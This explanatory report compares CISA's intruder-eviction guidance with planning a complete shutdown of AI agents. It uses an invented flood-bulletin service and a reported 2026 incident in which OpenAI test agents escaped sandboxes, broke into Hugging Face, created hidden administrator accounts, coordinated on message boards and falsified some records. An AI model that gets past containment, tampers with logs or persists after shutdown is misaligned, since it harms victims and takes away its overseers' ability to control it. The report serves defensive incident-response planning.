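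CISA plans to help some organizations more than others. CircleID's *CISA Unveils 2030 Strategy to Shift U.S. Cyber Defense* reports that the agency will set priorities by how likely a disruption is and how serious its consequences would be. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* adds that CISA will give lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", meaning general preparation for any kind of threat.

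This is a reasonable way to use a limited number of specialists, since an intruder in a regional power network could do more harm than one in the engineering company with 40 computers. But the power company is more likely to have its own security staff. The engineering company has fewer alternatives and may now be less likely to get CISA's help. It could also be more important than it looks if it has remote access to the power company's equipment, so CISA needs to count such connections when it ranks organizations.

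CISA has yet to explain how it will carry out the strategy. It plans to start reviewing its services within 60 days, produce an implementation plan within 180 days (by late April 2027) and report on progress within a year. According to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), which cites Nextgov, the strategy doesn't identify which services will receive fewer resources.

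### CISA's own staff

An organization that can't evict an intruder alone may turn to CISA, but CISA has lost many of its staff. MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says* reports that headcount fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to about 2,540 in May 2025 and 2,389 in March 2026, a drop of 28% overall.

The March figure came during a funding shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security, when only about 40% of CISA's staff were working. Andersen told Congress that six highly technical specialists, from teams such as threat hunting, had resigned on a single day. He also warned in writing that the shutdown might reduce the agency's ability to respond to new incidents. Losing six such specialists could affect an eviction more than losing many general staff, because the specialists can recognize an intruder's traces.

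By June, CISA was hiring again, with a plan to recruit 329 "mission-critical" staff and about 180 tentative offers due by the end of the month (Federal News Network, *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD*, 2026). The Homeland Security secretary thought the agency needed roughly 600 new employees. In September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). Andersen was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff.

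The White House announced in November that CISA had added more than 200 people to critical roles and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* notes that the announcement did not mention the earlier cuts. If all 600 joined after March and nobody else left, CISA would have about 2,990 employees, about 300 fewer than in January 2025.

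CISA's headcount is a poor measure of how many evictions it could support, because its employees also work on physical security and emergency communications. New responders may need months of experience before they can lead difficult cases. In August 2026, House Democrats asked GAO to examine how staffing cuts had affected CISA's work. In *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, Greig (2026) reports their concern that little was known about how the agency had replaced the knowledge of employees who left.

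## Planning a complete AI shutdown on the same lines

By 2026 the Rivers Bureau also has its own bulletin service, run by AI agents, which it may one day have to shut down completely. AI agents are programs in which a large language model chooses each action and carries it out with tools such as email or a database. The bureau's agents read river gauges, answer questions from town councils and send flood bulletins. One Tuesday the service warns the wrong town of a flood, then four more, and the director tells the engineers to switch it off. The engineers end the program at noon. At two the next morning, a nightly job restarts it and the false warnings resume.

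An AI system is completely shut down when none of its instances, subagents, scheduled jobs, queued tasks or credentials can act or restart it. An instance is one running copy of the system, and a subagent is an agent that another agent started to do part of its work. The system then comes back only if an authorized person decides to restart it.

This definition doesn't require deleting the model, whose files can stay in storage as long as nothing can load them without approval. The definition covers only what the operator runs. The bureau's agents use a model on an outside company's servers, so the bureau can shut down its own service completely while the company keeps serving the same model to other customers. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't shut down the copies on other people's computers.

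CISA's 2021 guidance concerns human intruders, and none of its steps deals with AI, so applying it to an AI shutdown is an analogy. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes a looser connection by treating a July 2026 incident at OpenAI as a failure of incident response, the field CISA's guidance belongs to. The incident is a useful check on the analogy because OpenAI had to find and stop many of its own agents.

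### How OpenAI found and stopped its agents

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with some safeguards switched off. Some agents reached the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report give these dates for what the company noticed and what it stopped:

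| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | No stop reported |
| 27 June | Unusual scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to a test | Nothing, because on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An intrusion into a software store that the agents shared | The store and the agents' credentials |
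| 19 July | Unusual use of accounts connected with the store | The test's active runs |
| 20 July | Evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | All new runs of the test |
| 23 July | – | All work with the main model's family, according to reports at the time |
| 29 July | Another version from that family, in light use | That version |

OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A team saw the message board in May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the intrusion on 5 July did not know how significant the communication between agents was.

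OpenAI handled the 5 July problem much as CISA would have wanted for a single compromised server. Responders took the store offline, preserved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the message board. But they treated the store as the problem, not the agents. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back online with a new message board.

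In an eviction, defenders would ask whether the intruder had returned through a foothold they missed or had broken in again. Here the operator had started new agents, and those agents found another weakness. A more thorough cleanup of the store might not have prevented that, but keeping the tests switched off would have. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

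OpenAI also learned where its agents had been partly from Hugging Face, their victim. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials from its own investigation, and the companies realized they were probably looking at the same incident.

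### How investigators counted the agents

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

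The result depended on how OpenAI searched its records, and neither of the two searches alone would have found every agent of interest. OpenAI first looked for signs of the intrusion and gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which are records of what individual agents did. A later search for any agent that had used the board found 1,196. Together the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, so roughly 100 of the original 285 were not in the larger set.

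To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They also found that some agents had communicated elsewhere, so the total of 1,200 probably leaves a few out.

This was a much better count than most organizations could make, and it took six days on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used other AI agents to read most of them, and caught those agents making mistakes. An operator can't wait for a count like this during an incident before deciding what to stop.

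The investigators also found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, a week before OpenAI began stopping them. They don't know why. Agents were active inside OpenAI's own network until 19 July, but activity on the board fell sharply by the end of 13 July, so anyone watching only the board might have thought the incident was over.

### Everything the agents can reach

For an AI system, the equivalent of a trust boundary is everything the agents' credentials can reach. If the bureau's agents can write to a file server, they may have left a scheduled job there. If they can open the staff mail system, they can read the engineers' plans to shut them down, so the engineers should make those plans somewhere else, as CISA's agencies did.

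The boundary also has to include anything that can start the agents. A program that launches the bulletin service might not share a password with any agent, so a map made only by tracing the agents' credentials outward would miss it.

Agents can also affect one another without sharing credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent whose results other agents come to trust, so an attacker who controls it can influence them all. CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped write the guidance, which CISA (2026) released on 1 May.

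If another of the bureau's systems closes roads whenever the bulletin service predicts a flood, shutting down the service leaves its last prediction in force. The engineers have to tell the people who run the road system to ignore that prediction.

### A register of agents

The agencies following CISA's guidance had to search for footholds the intruder had hidden, but an AI operator can keep a list of its agents from the start. The joint guidance recommends giving every agent its own identity and keys, recording them in a trusted registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running.

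Suppose the bureau's registry lists 44 agents, but 46 are running on its servers. Three of the running agents aren't in the registry. Two are subagents started by another subagent, and one is left over from a test in the spring. One registered agent is easy to overlook because it isn't running, but it could start later. The engineers therefore need to check for both unregistered agents that are running and registered agents that aren't.

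The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may start subagents in ways that operators can't always see. They also recommend refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. This limits the damage from an incomplete search, because a system that enforces the rule will block an unregistered agent even if nobody knows it exists. The rule doesn't help with systems that don't check the registry, such as an outside company's website.

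OpenAI's experience shows why a list of active work is not enough. The version it found on 29 July was in light use, six days after the company had reported the whole family shut down. OpenAI does not say how it found that version or what the version had been doing. With a list of every saved version of the model, in use or not, responders would have had something to check against.

### Access, keys and records

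CISA's first eviction step is to disconnect the network, and the equivalent for an AI system is to block the agents' network access and their tools. An agent that is still running but can't send email or change a file can do little harm while the engineers look for the other agents. The bureau can prepare by sending every action through one gateway, a program that passes the agents' requests to other systems. Closing the gateway then cuts off all the agents at once, including subagents nobody has counted, provided none has another route out.

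An abrupt block can leave work half done. If an agent has sent 140 of 300 genuine flood warnings when the gateway closes, someone has to send the other 160. The gateway should record each completed action so engineers can tell where the agent stopped.

In an AI shutdown, the equivalent of resetting every password is revoking every agent's keys. Short-lived keys make this easier. The joint guidance advises operators to replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when a job ends. If the bureau's keys last an hour and can't be renewed, an agent the engineers overlook loses its access within an hour. The engineers also have to disable whatever issues the keys, or new agents will get new ones.

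An operator can't revoke keys that it didn't issue. The agents at OpenAI used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users, and only Hugging Face or those users could revoke them. An operator in that position has to work out whose credentials its agents held and contact the owners quickly, which may mean admitting to an incident it doesn't yet understand.

After the stop, the operator watches for activity and shouldn't rely on records that the agents could alter. Wijk and colleagues found deliberately false records of some actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the cases they saw were small, easily spotted tests, but they couldn't rule out more successful tampering. The joint guidance recommends keeping agents in areas where they can't write to the logs and comparing several independent monitoring systems.

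### Shutting down the bulletin service

The bureau's service has six kinds of parts, all invented for this example:

- a coordinator, the agent that assigns work to the others
- up to 43 subagents, each responsible for one river
- a queue of questions from town councils
- a job that starts the coordinator at 02:00 every night if it isn't running
- a memory store, where agents save notes for later agents to read
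- a key held by a mapping company, which uses it every Thursday to install new flood maps by replacing the whole service with a fresh copy

After the false warnings return on Wednesday morning, the engineers draw up a full shutdown:

| Order | Action | Reason for doing it then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close the gateway and block the agents' network access | This stops the false warnings |
| 2 | Ask the duty forecasters to write bulletins by hand | Towns still need genuine warnings |
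| 3 | Switch off the nightly job, the queue and automatic restarts | Any of these could replace an agent that the engineers stop |
| 4 | Copy the logs and the memory store | The engineers will need them to find out what went wrong |
| 5 | Stop the coordinator, then the subagents | The coordinator replaces any subagent that stops |
| 6 | Disable the program that issues keys, then revoke every key, including the mapping company's | New keys could otherwise replace the old ones |
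| 7 | Lock the memory store | Future agents could read the old notes |
| 8 | Compare the registry with what is running, and keep watching | A part that the engineers missed may start later |

If the forecasters are ready, they can take over within minutes. Otherwise, the bureau has to choose between false warnings and no warnings. It should probably still close the gateway first and telephone the towns most at risk.

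Suppose the engineers finish by Wednesday noon but forget the mapping company's key. Nothing starts that afternoon or at 02:00 on Thursday, but at 09:00 the company uses its key to install new maps. The installation includes a fresh copy of the service, with its own coordinator, nightly job, network settings and program for issuing keys, which undoes most of the work in the table. The engineers also have to tell the company about the shutdown, or a technician there who is trying to help might request a new key and try again.

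Overlooking the nightly job would do less damage if the engineers had completed the other steps. The job would start a new coordinator at 02:00, but that coordinator would have no keys and no way to send email. It would become dangerous if someone reopened the gateway believing that nothing was running.

The memory store only contains notes, so it can't start anything. It becomes dangerous when the bureau repairs the service and deliberately switches it back on. If a note lists five towns that still need a flood warning, the new agents may send those warnings. At OpenAI, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and it helped them regain administrator access. The bureau should give the repaired service an empty store and copy across only the notes that an engineer has read.

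The length of the watch depends on the schedules. The bureau's longest known interval is the mapping company's, at one week, so an eight-day watch covers every regular event at least once.

### What an operator can do that CISA's agencies could not

The SVR built its footholds in secret on other organizations' networks. An AI operator, by contrast, usually owns or rents the machines its agents use, chooses their permissions and can rehearse the shutdown. It can also build shutdown controls in advance. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that organizations have ways to interrupt or halt their agents where necessary.

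These advantages remove most of the reasons to wait. Agencies following CISA's guidance waited to avoid alerting a patient intruder. The bureau's agents have no contact with the outside world once the gateway closes, so the engineers can search for the remaining parts afterwards. For most AI systems, an operator should therefore reverse CISA's order by stopping the system first and completing the list of its parts later.

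A quiet period after the shutdown is also stronger evidence that nothing was missed than one after the eviction. Suppose the engineers start with a 26% chance that they missed something, as in the eviction. Most parts of the bulletin service act at least once a week, so assume a missed part has a 99% chance of acting during the watch and the engineers have a 95% chance of noticing if it does. After a quiet watch, the chance that something remains falls to about 2%. In the eviction, against a patient SVR using ordinary accounts, 60 quiet days reduced that chance only to 25%.

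All this becomes less certain if the agents resist, though most give no sign of doing so. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as a byproduct of attempts to solve the test, which is different from trying to stay switched on. But the joint guidance warns that some AI systems can deceive strategically, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. An operator can allow for this with little effort by never relying on an agent to report that it has stopped, and by keeping the shutdown plan where agents can't read it.

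An agent can leave something behind even if it doesn't resist shutdown. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the company's agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Ending the agents' runs would not have deleted the accounts, whatever the agents' reasons for creating them.

### Speed, numbers and services that cannot stop

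Agents can do a lot while people are still deciding what an alert means. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours later. At 16:48, an agent created another administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

For the most severe alerts from its new monitoring, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule would have stopped the test at about 12:33 on 19 July, more than four hours before the agent created that account. It might also have changed the outcome on 27 June, when responders knew which test was causing the trouble and let it continue.

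The company is also building tools to halt tests across the organization by type of work, agent or test, so that responders don't have to find each run. It plans to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automatic shutdown suits research tests, where a false alarm wastes some computing time, but people could drown if a false alarm switched off the bureau's bulletins during a storm.

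Agencies following CISA's guidance could choose when to go offline, as the Rivers Bureau did with its holiday weekend, but an AI system may need to stop in the middle of a working day. The joint guidance advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would mostly avoid this problem. An organization that uses them for other tasks needs staff who can do the work by hand and who practice doing it. For this reason, the bureau's forecasters write one bulletin a week without the agents.

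Responders may depend on the system they want to stop. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the incident. They said they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Without it, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

Their work was possible because OpenAI had not shut down every model involved. It stopped the test and the family of its internal research model, which had driven most of the activity, but kept offering GPT-5.6 Sol to customers with its usual safeguards. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title as the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to Sol. OpenAI had a reasonable case for leaving Sol on, but anyone planning a complete shutdown has to decide beforehand whether "the system" means a model, a service or everything the agents touched.

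### The case for ordinary configuration control

Some security specialists would say that eviction is the wrong model and that a shutdown should use configuration control instead. This is the routine practice of keeping an approved record of what runs on an organization's computers and allowing only authorized people to change it. To shut down the bulletin service this way, an engineer changes the approved number of agents from 44 to zero. Management software then compares the record with the machines and stops anything the record doesn't include.

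The joint guidance gives this view some support. It recommends that organizations handle AI security within their existing security frameworks because "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". It also recommends a registry, limited permissions and tested incident plans, but gives no procedure for stopping every agent at once.

Most organizations will stop an AI system because it has a fault, costs too much or has reached the end of a contract, and treating these shutdowns as intrusions would waste days on rebuilding clean machines. Engineers also use configuration control every time they update a program, so they will know how to do it in an emergency, but they may never have rehearsed an eviction. The bureau's two main mistakes, the nightly job and the mapping company's key, were gaps in its records that a good configuration system would have prevented.

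The weakness of this approach is that it assumes only authorized people have changed anything. That was no longer true at OpenAI by July, because agents had created accounts that no approved record would have contained. Setting the number of approved agents to zero would have left those accounts in place. The joint guidance acknowledges a broader version of the problem, which is that controls designed for people don't always work well for autonomous agents.

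The choice can depend on what the agents were able to change. If they could only read data and send messages through a gateway, configuration control should be enough. If they could create accounts, issue keys or schedule programs, or if nobody is sure whether they could, the operator should also search every system the agents could reach and rebuild any it can't account for.

At the Rivers Bureau, the subagents could only read gauges and draft text, so the engineers set the number of subagents to zero and move on. The coordinator had permission to schedule jobs, so they search every server it could reach and find a job that none of them wrote. The job was set to start a new coordinator on the first of each month, after their eight-day watch would have ended.
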